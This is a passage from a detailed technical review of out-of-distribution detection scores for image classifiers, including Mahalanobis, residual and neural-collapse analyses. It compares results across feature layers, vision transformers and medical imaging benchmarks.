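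This is a correlation, and an experiment in the same study casts doubt on a simple causal reading. Janiak and colleagues replace each feature $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, where $\beta=0$ leaves the feature unchanged, $\beta=1$ gives it length one, and a negative value exaggerates differences in length. They choose $\beta$ from ID data by finding a turning point in $m|s|$. For most networks, this turning point is a maximum, even though lower values go with better detection across networks. They acknowledge that the relation between networks need not hold within one network. The product may still be useful for choosing $\beta$, but reducing it will not always improve detection.

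Choosing $\beta$ this way improves only slightly on ordinary normalisation ($\beta=1$). It lowers the average FPR95 from 37.6% to 37.2% and does better on 13 of the 21 networks. The best $\beta$ varies widely between networks and OOD sets and is sometimes negative, so feature length sometimes carries useful information.

Further experiments rotate the features' deviations from their class means and alter the covariance eigenvalues. These changes affect how much the Mahalanobis score varies among ID images, as the algebra predicts. The experiments don't measure OOD detection, so they support only the first half of the proposed explanation, that geometry affects the stability of ID scores.

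### Neural collapse

Class clustering offers another explanation. In full neural collapse, every training feature lies at its class mean. The centred class means have equal length and are as far apart in angle as possible, so for $C$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its centred mean.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use eight measures of how closely a network matches this pattern, all computed from its training features and weights. The table shows four of them, for which zero means full collapse.

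| Measure | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within classes, relative to variation between them | 0.002–0.010 | 0.012–0.037 |
| Variation in the lengths of the class means | 0.02–0.07 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Average departure from the ideal cosine between class means | 0.08–0.24 | 0.12–0.38 |
| Self-duality | 0.03–0.13 | 0.85–1.27 |

Self-duality compares the weight matrix $W$ with the matrix $M$ of centred class means:

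$$\left\lVert \frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}-\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert}\right\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(W,M).$$

When the weight and class-mean matrices are each flattened into one vector, the cosine between them is 0.94–0.98 for VGG-13 but only 0.37–0.57 for the ViTs. The ViTs' weight vectors are about as evenly arranged as VGG-13's, so the large difference in self-duality arises mainly because those vectors align poorly with the class means. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the ViTs retain structure from pretraining on other classes, but they call this interpretation exploratory.

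Collapse should help scores that compare a feature with a class direction. If every ID feature lies at its class mean and the weights align with the means, each ID feature has a cosine of 1 with the correct weight vector. An OOD feature between the class directions has a lower cosine. This is consistent with CTM's strong results on VGG-13, since the study's version of CTM uses the weight vectors. When the weights are less aligned with the means, fDBD can do better because it measures distances to the class boundaries.

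*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of a feature's class distances to the normalised Mahalanobis score. Under the same geometry, an ID feature should be close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances should vary more than those of an OOD feature. In the ideal case, the squared distance is 0 to one class and $q$ to each of the other $C-1$, which gives a standard deviation of $q\sqrt{C-1}/C$. That is 0.30$q$ for ten classes but only 0.03$q$ for 1,000, so the relative signal shrinks as the number of classes grows. A base-size ViT also cannot reach the ideal arrangement on ImageNet, because 1,000 equally spaced class means need 999 dimensions and its features have only 768.

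### Can neural collapse predict the best score?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether networks with similar geometry also rank the detection scores similarly. They used a Mantel test to correlate the distances between networks on the collapse measures with the distances between the networks' score rankings. The correlation was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the ViTs. All four correlations were statistically significant and remained so after controlling for performance on ID data.

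The training dataset may still explain part of the link. In three of the four groups, the individual measure most strongly related to the rankings was how far the angles between weight vectors depart from the ideal. For VGG-13, this departure falls from about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 to 0.07 on Tiny ImageNet, so it varies with the dataset and its number of classes. The overall correlation remained significant in only three of the four groups after controlling for the dataset.

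A stronger causal test would change the amount of collapse during training while keeping the dataset and architecture fixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave this test to future work. However, they cite *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025), which varied collapse during training and reported that more collapse helped OOD detection. This result supports a causal effect of collapse on detection in general, but not the claim that collapse determines which score is best.

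The study tested whether geometry can predict which scores will be useful for a new network. For each of the 22 scores, a logistic regression used the eight geometry measures to predict whether that score would be in the top group. The regressions were fitted on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18. This produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network, without using any OOD images for that network.

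The table shows regret, meaning how much worse the best shortlisted score is than the best of all 22. Regret is measured in AUGRC, apparently multiplied by 1,000.

| Shift | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduces regret by 55–80% compared with CTM, the strongest fixed choice. Much of this comes from allowing eight attempts instead of one, since a random shortlist of the same size achieves more than half of the reduction. Using the geometry to choose the shortlist cuts regret by a further 36% on near and mid shifts and 65% on far shifts. But regret is calculated from only the best score on the list, and someone without OOD examples still has to choose among the eight.

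The method doesn't transfer well to other kinds of network. On fine-tuned ViTs and 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one. Training the predictor on ViTs from other datasets didn't help. The evidence therefore supports using collapse measures to choose scores for closely related convolutional networks trained on small datasets, but not more widely.

### Removing directions with PCA

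In another experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier projected each feature onto a principal subspace before computing a score, which removes exactly the part the residual measures. The global version uses one subspace for all classes, while the class-predicted version uses a subspace fitted to the class the network predicts.

On the convolutional networks, global projection improved Mahalanobis in 50 of 64 comparisons, with an average AUGRC gain of 24.1 on the same scale. It also improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70–80% of comparisons. Removing the low-energy directions therefore helps several distance scores, even though the residual score uses only those directions. They may contain a useful signal that Mahalanobis weights badly because it divides by very small variances.

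Using class-predicted subspaces for the PCA reconstruction error gave the largest gain. It improved AUGRC by 38.6 on the convolutional networks, with gains in all 32 comparisons, and by 11.6 on the ViTs, with gains in 26 of 32. This supports the idea that ignoring class information makes the reconstruction error less effective.

For most other scores, the best filter depends on the network. On the ViTs, global projection improved the logit scores by only 0.50–0.65, while class-predicted projection improved GradNorm, a score based on gradients, by 5.9. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this to collapse, arguing that one shared subspace is enough for well-clustered features but not for the ViTs. The filtering experiment shows that changing the features improves the scores, but not that collapse is the reason, since the two groups of networks also differ in architecture and pretraining.

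A large improvement also doesn't guarantee a good final result. On the convolutional networks, filtering improved Mahalanobis a lot, but Mahalanobis still ranked below the top group.

### Normalisation on smaller datasets

The same is true of normalisation on the smaller datasets in that benchmark. But on ImageNet networks, the normalised score ranks first more often than any other score, while plain Mahalanobis ranks first in only 6% of cases.

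Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 results look more favourable. Normalisation lowers the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%, and the normalised score is the best of the seven scores in their main comparison on seven of the eight networks. The average gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points on ImageNet, although they describe the CIFAR-100 improvement as smaller.

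The choice of networks and competing scores probably explains much of the disagreement. Normalisation gained an average of 9.7 points on the five of eight networks with ImageNet pretraining. It gained 6.2 points on the three ResNet-type networks, where the normalised score still accepted 68–75% of OOD images. The main comparison also omits CTM and fDBD, two of the strongest scores on VGG-13 in the other benchmark. Both already limit the influence of feature length, so normalisation gives Mahalanobis no particular advantage over them.

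## Which layer supplies the features

A detector can also take its features from an earlier layer. Training optimizes the late layers to separate the classes, so they may lose other properties that can show an image is unusual, such as its grain or colour balance. Early layers keep more of those properties but carry little information about which object is present.

The shape of the features also changes with depth. For a standard 224-pixel image, the first stage of a ResNet-50 produces 256 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, or about 803,000 numbers. The last stage produces 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. A covariance matrix for 803,000 numbers would be far too large, so detectors usually average each channel over all positions. Averaging discards spatial variation, so a channel that is 0 over half the image and 2 over the other half gets the same average as a channel that is 1 everywhere. This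 probably loses more information in early layers, where each feature covers a small patch of the image.

### From several layers to one

The full method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers, each with its own class means and covariance, and adds the scores:

$$S_{\text{multi}}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, S^{(\ell)}_{\text{Maha}}(x).$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that best separate ID images from OOD images. Tajwar and colleagues explain that the method therefore assumes access to some OOD images, and that layers that don't help separate the two groups get weights near zero.

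Adversarial images can replace OOD images. The implementation in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses adversarial changes of magnitude 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the altered images look identical to the originals. Weights that detect such changes may not work for photographs of unfamiliar animals.

Many later studies, including Tajwar et al., use only the last feature layer. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) tests two versions that need no OOD images, one using the last feature layer alone and the other using an equally weighted sum over all layers. The paper argues that tuning on one OOD set biases a detector towards that set.

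Wang and colleagues found that adding lower-level features on BiT cut the average AUROC of Mahalanobis from 86.62% to 56%, far below the 77.25% of maximum softmax probability. They don't explain how they combined the layers, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the added layers or the weights given to them caused the drop.

### Bad layers or bad weights

Adding an uninformative score can make detection much worse. Suppose the last-layer scores of ID and OOD images form two bell curves three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 98%. Now add an independent score from another layer that has the same distribution for both groups and three times the spread. The AUROC of the sum is only 75%. The last layer is as informative as before, but the second score adds noise to the sum.

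Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested another way of combining layers. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Average the features of several evenly spaced layers over positions, and scale each layer's vector to length one.
2. Join the vectors into one long vector, and find its 512-dimensional principal subspace with PCA.
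3. Compute a Mahalanobis score inside the subspace and a squared residual outside it, and multiply the two.

PRISM therefore includes early layers but needs no layer weights. The table gives AUROC averaged over near, far and "extreme" OOD images, with equal weight for each group. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe.

| Score | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
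|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | last | 88.66% | 63.83% | 89.83% |
| Mahalanobis | weighted sum over several | 91.79% | 78.24% | 54.41% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | last | 91.08% | 80.53% | 89.88% |
| KNN | last | 91.49% | 80.87% | 85.64% |
| Residual | last | 86.41% | 52.10% | 84.23% |
| GRAM | many | 91.78% | 85.00% | 85.61% |
| PRISM | several, joined | 94.50% | 86.62% | 89.96% |

The weighted sum fails on ImageNet about as badly as it did for Wang and colleagues. PRISM also uses early layers and doesn't fail, so the method of combination is probably the main cause. But early layers bring almost no benefit even in PRISM, which leads last-layer normalised Mahalanobis by only 0.08 points.

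With the added layers, PRISM's Mahalanobis part alone reaches 89.94% on ImageNet, about the same as Mahalanobis on the last layer. Its residual part alone reaches 76.39%, nearly eight points below the last-layer residual. The extra layers may not be the only cause of the difference, because the joined vector is also longer and PRISM discards a different number of directions.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PRISM beats normalised Mahalanobis by 3.4 and 6.1 points. The extreme group may contribute to these gains. For the CIFAR networks it consists of medical and industrial images, and low-level texture and colour could be enough to detect many of them.

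Different implementations of the weighted sum also give very different results. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) lists an AUROC of 60.43% for near-OOD images and 73.90% for far-OOD images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Even with a perfect score on a third, extreme group, the average over the three groups would be only 78.1%, compared with 91.79% in the table. The near and far test sets are the same as those used for the table, so the gap must come mainly from the implementation, which again points to how the layers are combined.

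### Reconstruction error at intermediate layers

Ndiour and colleagues avoided the weighting problem by scoring each layer separately. Their 2020 results cover a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Each table cell gives the AUROC with SVHN (house numbers) as the OOD data, followed by the AUROC with LSUN (scene photographs).

| Network and layer | Mahalanobis | PCA reconstruction error | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
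|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, last | 95.2 / 95.1 | 96.7 / 95.3 | 93.9 / 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 86.4 / 72.5 | 48.5 / 65.2 | 92.4 / 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, earliest tested | 94.6 / 98.8 | 77.2 / 95.3 | 98.5 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100, last | 73.6 / 90.6 | 76.8 / 92.8 | 75.8 / 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100, second from last | 75.0 / 97.3 | 79.3 / 97.1 | 75.9 / 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100, third from last | 91.2 / 98.7 | 93.2 / 98.4 | 95.8 / 98.3 |
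| CIFAR-100, earliest tested | 91.5 / 98.5 | 93.1 / 98.3 | 93.4 / 98.2 |

On CIFAR-100, moving to an earlier layer matters more than changing the score. With house numbers as OOD, all three scores do about 16 to 20 points better at the two earliest layers than at the last. On CIFAR-10, with the same OOD data, the ordinary PCA error works best at the last layer and does slightly worse than chance at the middle layer.

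The middle layer's features may leave too few dimensions for a useful residual. With all classes pooled, the features span 255 of the layer's 256 dimensions, and retaining 99.5% of their variance takes 239, which leaves only 17 directions in which an image could look unusual. This can't be the whole explanation, because the PCA error works much better on the earliest layer, where nearly as large a share of directions is retained (463 of 512).

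Ndiour and colleagues argue that features before the last layer are often far from Gaussian and may lie near a curved surface, which a flat subspace fits poorly. Kernel PCA can fit such a surface, but mapping its result back to the original feature space has no unique solution, so the reconstruction is approximate.

The results mostly fit the paper's argument. Across three networks, including one trained on house numbers, the kernel version has the higher AUROC in 10 of 14 comparisons at earlier layers and in none of the six at the last layer. The comparison may slightly favour the kernel version because it has an extra setting, which was chosen using the held-out Tiny ImageNet images.

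These tests don't cover near-OOD images. The LSUN images were also resized, which can leave pixel-level traces that an early layer could detect without any information about the scene.

The 2022 paper by Ndiour and colleagues omits the last CIFAR-100 layer, so its "Layer0" for that network is the 2020 "Layer1", the second from last in the table.

### Depth and the kind of shift

Guglielmo and Masana also examined near-OOD images. They computed an energy score at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, treating each layer's activations as logits. The best layers for detecting new classes tend to be late ones, while early layers do well at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

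The second result is less useful than it looks because OpenOOD counts corrupted images of the training classes as ID, so an early layer that responds strongly to blur could cause more false alarms.

Choosing the best hidden layer using the test labels raises AUROC from 87.58% to 90.25% on near-OOD images and from 91.21% to 96.00% on far-OOD images. The higher figures are optimistic limits. The test labels also determine the direction of the score, because at some layers the OOD images have lower energy than the ID images.

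*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of pretrained network, including supervised ViTs, CLIP and DINOv2, using ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and images of plants, scenes and textures as the OOD data. Most networks detected OOD images best at or near the final layer, and in the few exceptions, earlier layers gave only small, inconsistent gains.

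This comparison uses confidence scores and puts early layers at a disadvantage, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues reuse for each layer the classifier or projection that the network learned for its final features. A Mahalanobis, KNN or residual score could instead be fitted to each layer separately. None of these ImageNet studies reports those three scores layer by layer, so the best layer for each score, on near or far shifts, is still unknown at that scale.

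### Class tokens, averaged patches and normalisation

Using features from a transformer requires choosing a vector as well as a layer. A standard ViT adds an extra vector, the class token, to the sequence of patch vectors, and only the class token reaches the classifier at the end of the network. *ViTGuard* (2024) reports that averaging the patch vectors instead gives similar classification accuracy.

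*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the class token because the classifier discards the other final vectors, while PRISM averages the vectors at each layer it uses. In a classifier that uses only the class token, the patch outputs of the last block don't affect the logits, so the training loss doesn't shape them directly. Their average could contain extra information about an image, or mostly irrelevant variation.

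Pretraining seems to determine how much class information the class token and the patch average each retain. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compares their classification accuracy. On a dataset of bird species, DINOv2's class token reaches 89.49% and its patch average only 68.55%. The two are about equal for a supervised ViT, and the patch average is better for BEiT, which is pretrained by filling in hidden patches. These results suggest that averaging DINOv2's patches would make it harder to recognise a new species as new, though they don't measure OOD detection.

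Another choice is whether to take the features before or after the final normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $m$ of a vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale $g$ and offset $b$ to each entry:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-m}{s} + b,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After the division, every vector with 768 entries has length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The original spread of the entries is gone, so a detector that needs it has to use the features before this step.

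The scale and offset in layer normalisation then make the lengths unequal again, because a vector becomes longer if its largest entries are the ones with a large scale. Swin also averages its patch vectors after normalising them, and the average is shorter when they differ more. Scaling features to length one can therefore still help after layer normalisation, as it did on SwinV2-B. Wang and colleagues use the vector just before the classifier, which comes after the final normalisation in a standard ViT.

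*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) tested features from different points inside each transformer block. Activations inside the feed-forward part worked best when the new data differed strongly from the pretraining data, while the normalised output of the attention part was better when the difference was small. The paper measured how well a linear classifier could learn new tasks from frozen features, so the results show which features keep class information under a shift, but not which ones best separate ID from OOD images.

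### Choosing layers without OOD images

ID images show how the features of familiar inputs vary at each layer, but not where the features of unfamiliar inputs will fall. Two layers can fit the training data equally well and respond differently to a new object. OOD validation images can reveal this difference only if they resemble the images the detector will be used on. When Krumpl and colleagues fitted layer weights for an ImageNet classifier, they got different weights with SSB-hard than with NINCO, although both are near-OOD sets.

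FeatNorm, one of the rules that Krumpl and colleagues tested, selects one block and uses the norm of that block's features as the score. It reaches 93.32% AUROC on the small images of CIFAR-10, second only to PRISM, but 73.38% on the larger images of ImageNet-1K, more than 16 points below last-layer Mahalanobis.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues propose a rule for CLIP that combines layers. It averages the confidence scores of up to five layers, always including the final one. For each possible combination, the rule sorts the scores of unlabelled ID images into a histogram and computes its entropy,

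$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. It then picks the combination with the lowest entropy, which is the one whose ID scores are most concentrated. The table shows the effect on average FPR95 over the four far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

| CLIP network | Final layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.61% | 29.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.27% | 30.70% |
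| ResNet-50x4 | 45.16% | 41.61% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.16% | 37.09% |

The gain is large on the two base-size ViTs and almost zero on ViT-L/14. On ViT-B/16, FPR95 improves on average but rises from 37.41% to 45.58% on the scene photographs of SUN. On near-OOD images, the rule lowers FPR95 from 79.69% to 66.74% on NINCO and from 90.47% to 82.80% on SSB-hard, but most of these images are still misclassified as in-distribution.

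Low entropy is a questionable guide to detection, because a score that was identical for every image would have zero entropy and detect nothing. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also found that random combinations of layers performed about as well on average as those chosen by entropy, but varied much more. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging several CLIP layers, and the entropy rule may mainly help to avoid bad combinations.

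Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid selecting a layer. They collected the energies of all layers into one short vector per image and applied standard detectors to it. On CIFAR-10, the best version used nearest neighbours and reached 85.09% AUROC on near-OOD images and 88.98% on far-OOD images. The ordinary energy score, computed from the logits alone, was more than two points higher on both.

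## Results on medical and other specialised data

The best layer for detecting an OOD image depends on how the image differs from the training data, and in hospitals the difference is often a new scanner or stain rather than a new kind of object. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rankings of scores on everyday photographs also hold for medical images in *OpenMIBOOD*. They extended OpenOOD's code to three benchmarks built from 14 datasets and ran 24 post-hoc scores on each benchmark.

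| Benchmark | What the classifier identifies | Same classes, new appearance | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | dividing cells, look-alikes or other tissue | other scanners | other tumours, some from dogs | cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR | instruments in gallbladder surgery | smoke | other instruments and operations | bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3 | Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI | another scanner, another type of MRI | strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

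OpenOOD counts images that differ from the training data only in appearance as ID. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that a medical detector should be able to flag these images, because a classifier trained on few patients may perform poorly on them. Each benchmark uses one trained network and between 181 and 427 ID test images, so gaps of a point or two between scores mean little.

### Nearly the reverse of OpenOOD's ranking

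The table gives near-OOD AUROC. The last column comes from the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, which includes the same scores on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.84% | 97.11% | 99.46% | 96.14% | 54.48% |
| ViM | 62.67% | 81.14% | 98.40% | 80.74% | 72.08% |
| Residual | 65.78% | 76.99% | 96.70% | 79.82% | 48.37% |
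| Mahalanobis | 63.21% | 76.48% | 96.15% | 78.61% | 55.44% |
| KNN | 61.63% | 55.44% | 97.66% | 71.58% | 71.10% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.23% | 67.73% | 71.69% | 63.88% | 76.99% |
| ASH | 56.02% | 40.17% | 76.52% | 57.57% | 79.63% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.90% | 50.16% | 53.50% | 53.19% | 76.02% |
| Energy | 56.85% | 40.18% | 49.39% | 48.81% | 76.35% |

The five best scores on the medical images rank between 19th and 24th on ImageNet. Across the 24 scores, the rank correlation between the medical and ImageNet averages is about −0.47.

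Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, which may give more compact features that suit distance scores. They didn't test this. The network could matter as much as the images, because the ImageNet column comes from a single ResNet-50. Mahalanobis and ViM also beat energy by a wide margin on Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the ID data. The medical results therefore conflict with OpenOOD's ImageNet table more than with ImageNet results in general.

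The last column also gives results for the residual used alone, which the OpenOOD tables omit. Its near-OOD AUROC of 48.37% is the lowest of all 24 scores. Its far-OOD average is 66.99%, 22 points below what Wang and colleagues measured on the same three sets with a ResNet-50d. Mahalanobis falls by 17 points between the same two networks, so the two scores do seem to rise and fall together.

### When there are only a few classes

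The MIDOG classifier is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and three logits, so at least 2,045 directions have no effect on any logit score.

The logits can also be misleading. The OASIS-3 classifier was trained on T1-weighted MRI scans. On T2-weighted scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 19.4%, so the classifier is usually more confident about T2-weighted scans than T1-weighted ones. The residual separates the two types perfectly. In the surgical benchmark, the classifier assigns the label "grasper" with an average probability of 79% on ID images and 94% on images from robotic operations on pigs. On the pig images, energy has an AUROC of 14.4% and the residual has an AUROC of 95.5%.

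Relative Mahalanobis, a good choice for near-OOD images on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, does worse than plain Mahalanobis on all three medical benchmarks. The small number of classes offers a simple explanation. The all-class covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^\top,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$. With $C$ classes, the added term affects at most $C-1$ directions. After rescaling the space so that $\Sigma$ is the identity, the two distances agree in every other direction, and the subtraction cancels those directions exactly.

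The relative score therefore uses a single direction of the feature space on OASIS-3, which has two classes. It uses two directions on MIDOG, which has three classes, and six on PhaKIR, which has seven, compared with up to 999 on ImageNet. It falls below plain Mahalanobis by 24.5 points on OASIS-3, 11.0 on MIDOG and 8.8 on PhaKIR. Three benchmarks can't establish a trend, but the algebra is a good reason to avoid the relative score when a classifier has only a few classes.

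### Far-OOD images that are harder than near-OOD ones

On PhaKIR, the residual's AUROC falls from 77.0% on near-OOD images to 57.3% on far-OOD ones, and ViM's falls from 81.1% to 55.3%. The bowel polyps are the harder of the two far-OOD sets for both scores. But 990 of the 1,000 polyp images contain no surgical instrument, so the classifier's "no instrument" class is correct for them, even though they come from a different medical field.

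For frames with medium smoke, KNN has an AUROC of 24.0% and the residual 39.1%. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instruments, which would explain values near 50% but not values far below it. All the smoke-free test frames come from one video outside the training set. The smoky test frames come from that video and the four training videos, so many of them show operations that the classifier was trained on. A detector that responds to the operation more than to the smoke would therefore tend to give the smoke-free frames higher out-of-distribution scores than the smoky ones.

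ViM reaches 63.6% on the same frames. The main text of *OpenMIBOOD* reports the opposite, that the residual does well and the energy term lowers ViM's performance, but the supplement's figures don't support this. Energy alone has an AUROC of 23.7%, so it is unlikely to explain ViM's advantage over the residual. A more likely cause is the tuned dimension setting, which was 256 for ViM and 128 for the residual. ViM's four-point lead on the near-OOD sets is therefore weak evidence that adding logits to the residual helps.

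### New scanners, new tissue and the choice of layer

MIDOG makes it possible to separate a change of scanner from a change of tissue. The domains in the second row of the table contain new tumour types but have the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the ID images. The AUROCs are averages over domains.

| Change | Mahalanobis, several layers | Residual | Mahalanobis | KNN | Maximum softmax probability |
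|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 99.2% | 60.3% | 58.6% | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| Tumour only | 72.6% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Tumour and imaging conditions | 99.5% | 68.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| Different cell preparation and stain | 100.0% | 92.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% | 80.9% |

The multi-layer score detects a new scanner almost perfectly but is much weaker when only the tissue changes. It mostly responds to how an image was made, and Gutbrod and colleagues call its top ranking potentially misleading. Its layer weights also rely on validation images from the same OOD domains. The score is still useful to someone who wants an alarm whenever the scanner changes, but those alarms would be a nuisance if the classifier works well on the new scanner.

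Chest X-rays give similar evidence about depth. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs and computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. In one test, the OOD images showed patients with pacemakers, which were absent from the training images. In the other, the network was trained on X-rays of men and the OOD images were of women.

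| Network and OOD images | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| VGG16, pacemakers | 55.8% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-18, women | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| VGG16, women | 55.2% | 76.3% |

These AUROCs are upper limits because the best layer was chosen using the OOD test images. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial grey squares or white rings to X-rays, the best layer for detection differed between the two shapes, and layer weights that suited one shape worsened detection of the other.

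An equally weighted sum over layers reached 64.5% for pacemakers on the ResNet-18, and leaving out the last hidden layer raised this to 71.4%. Anthony and Kamnitsas propose keeping four separate detectors at different depths and rejecting an image if any of them flags it. With the best thresholds found by search, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.4% across both tests, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They describe their result as an upper bound. Using several detectors also increases false alarms. If four independent detectors each accept 95% of ID images, only 81% pass all four.

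On ImageNet, most networks detected OOD images best at or near the final layer, but on the medical data early layers did better. The medical tests concern appearance more than new classes, because a pacemaker or a patient's sex doesn't change the correct diagnosis. Early layers also did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Mahalanobis distance inside the residual

The residual score adds up squared deviations without considering how much each direction normally varies. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, propose a correction. They train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector and reconstructs it, on ID features. The residual $r$ is the feature minus its reconstruction, and the score is

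$$S_{\text{MaRS}}(x) = r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r,$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the residuals on ID images. No class labels are necessary.

On MIDOG, fewer than a third of the directions contain over 90% of the ID residual variance. Di Salvo and colleagues used breast cell samples from the far group as OOD images and, in each direction, divided their average squared residual by that of the ID images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions.

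A rough calculation shows how much reweighting the directions can widen the gap between OOD and ID images. Suppose a third of the directions hold 90% of the ID variance, and the average squared component is the same for OOD and ID images along these directions but 1.64 times as large for OOD images along the rest. The average squared length is then only 6% larger for OOD images, because the other directions contribute a tenth of the ID total. Dividing each squared component by its ID variance raises their share to two thirds, and the OOD average is then 43% larger.

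The table compares AUROCs on frozen features from a small ViT. The chest X-ray test uses adults as ID and children as OOD, and the skin test uses different kinds of lesion for each.

| Score | MIDOG, new scanner | MIDOG, near | MIDOG, far | Chest X-ray | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 92.09% | 82.92% | 100.00% | 92.90% | 57.25% | 85.03% |
| Autoencoder residual | 86.48% | 77.80% | 99.87% | 92.73% | 50.90% | 81.56% |
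| Normalised Mahalanobis | 92.56% | 83.80% | 99.99% | 93.09% | 57.24% | 85.34% |
| MaRS | 93.43% | 83.43% | 99.98% | 94.00% | 59.24% | 86.01% |

MaRS scores 4.5 points higher than the plain length of the same kind of autoencoder residual, but only 1.0 point higher than the ordinary PCA residual. Much of the benefit of reweighting therefore comes from making up for the autoencoder, which does worse than PCA when scored by length. Di Salvo and colleagues don't report a Mahalanobis distance on the PCA residual, which would be the obvious intermediate test. The plain residual already separates the far MIDOG images perfectly, so reweighting can't improve the result there. The 1.64 ratio explains how reweighting could help, but it isn't evidence that it helped on those images.

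MaRS leads normalised Mahalanobis by 0.7 points. Di Salvo and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but their test counts each fixed Mahalanobis result three times to match three runs of MaRS, and three of the five test sets share the same ID data. The evidence that MaRS is better in general is therefore weaker than the test result implies.

As on ImageNet, changing the network has a much larger effect than refining the score. On the same MIDOG splits, the residual's near-OOD AUROC is 65.8% with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 of *OpenMIBOOD* and 82.9% with the frozen ViT. For a new scanner, it rises from 60.3% to 92.1%. The ViT was never trained on the cell labels, so nothing in its training favoured discarding scanner differences, although its architecture and pretraining differ too.

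ViM doesn't show this gain. Its near-OOD AUROC is 47.0% with a linear classifier trained on the frozen features, which is 36 points lower than the residual score alone achieves.

### Plankton, bubbles and conversations

Underwater cameras that photograph plankton also capture bubbles, particles and species the classifier wasn't trained on. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) divides 92 image categories into 54 ID classes, 26 near-OOD groups of plankton and 12 far-OOD groups of bubbles, particles and body fragments. All 92 categories come from the same monitoring dataset, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising another dataset's style. A further far-OOD group contains images from standard datasets, including CIFAR and one of house numbers.

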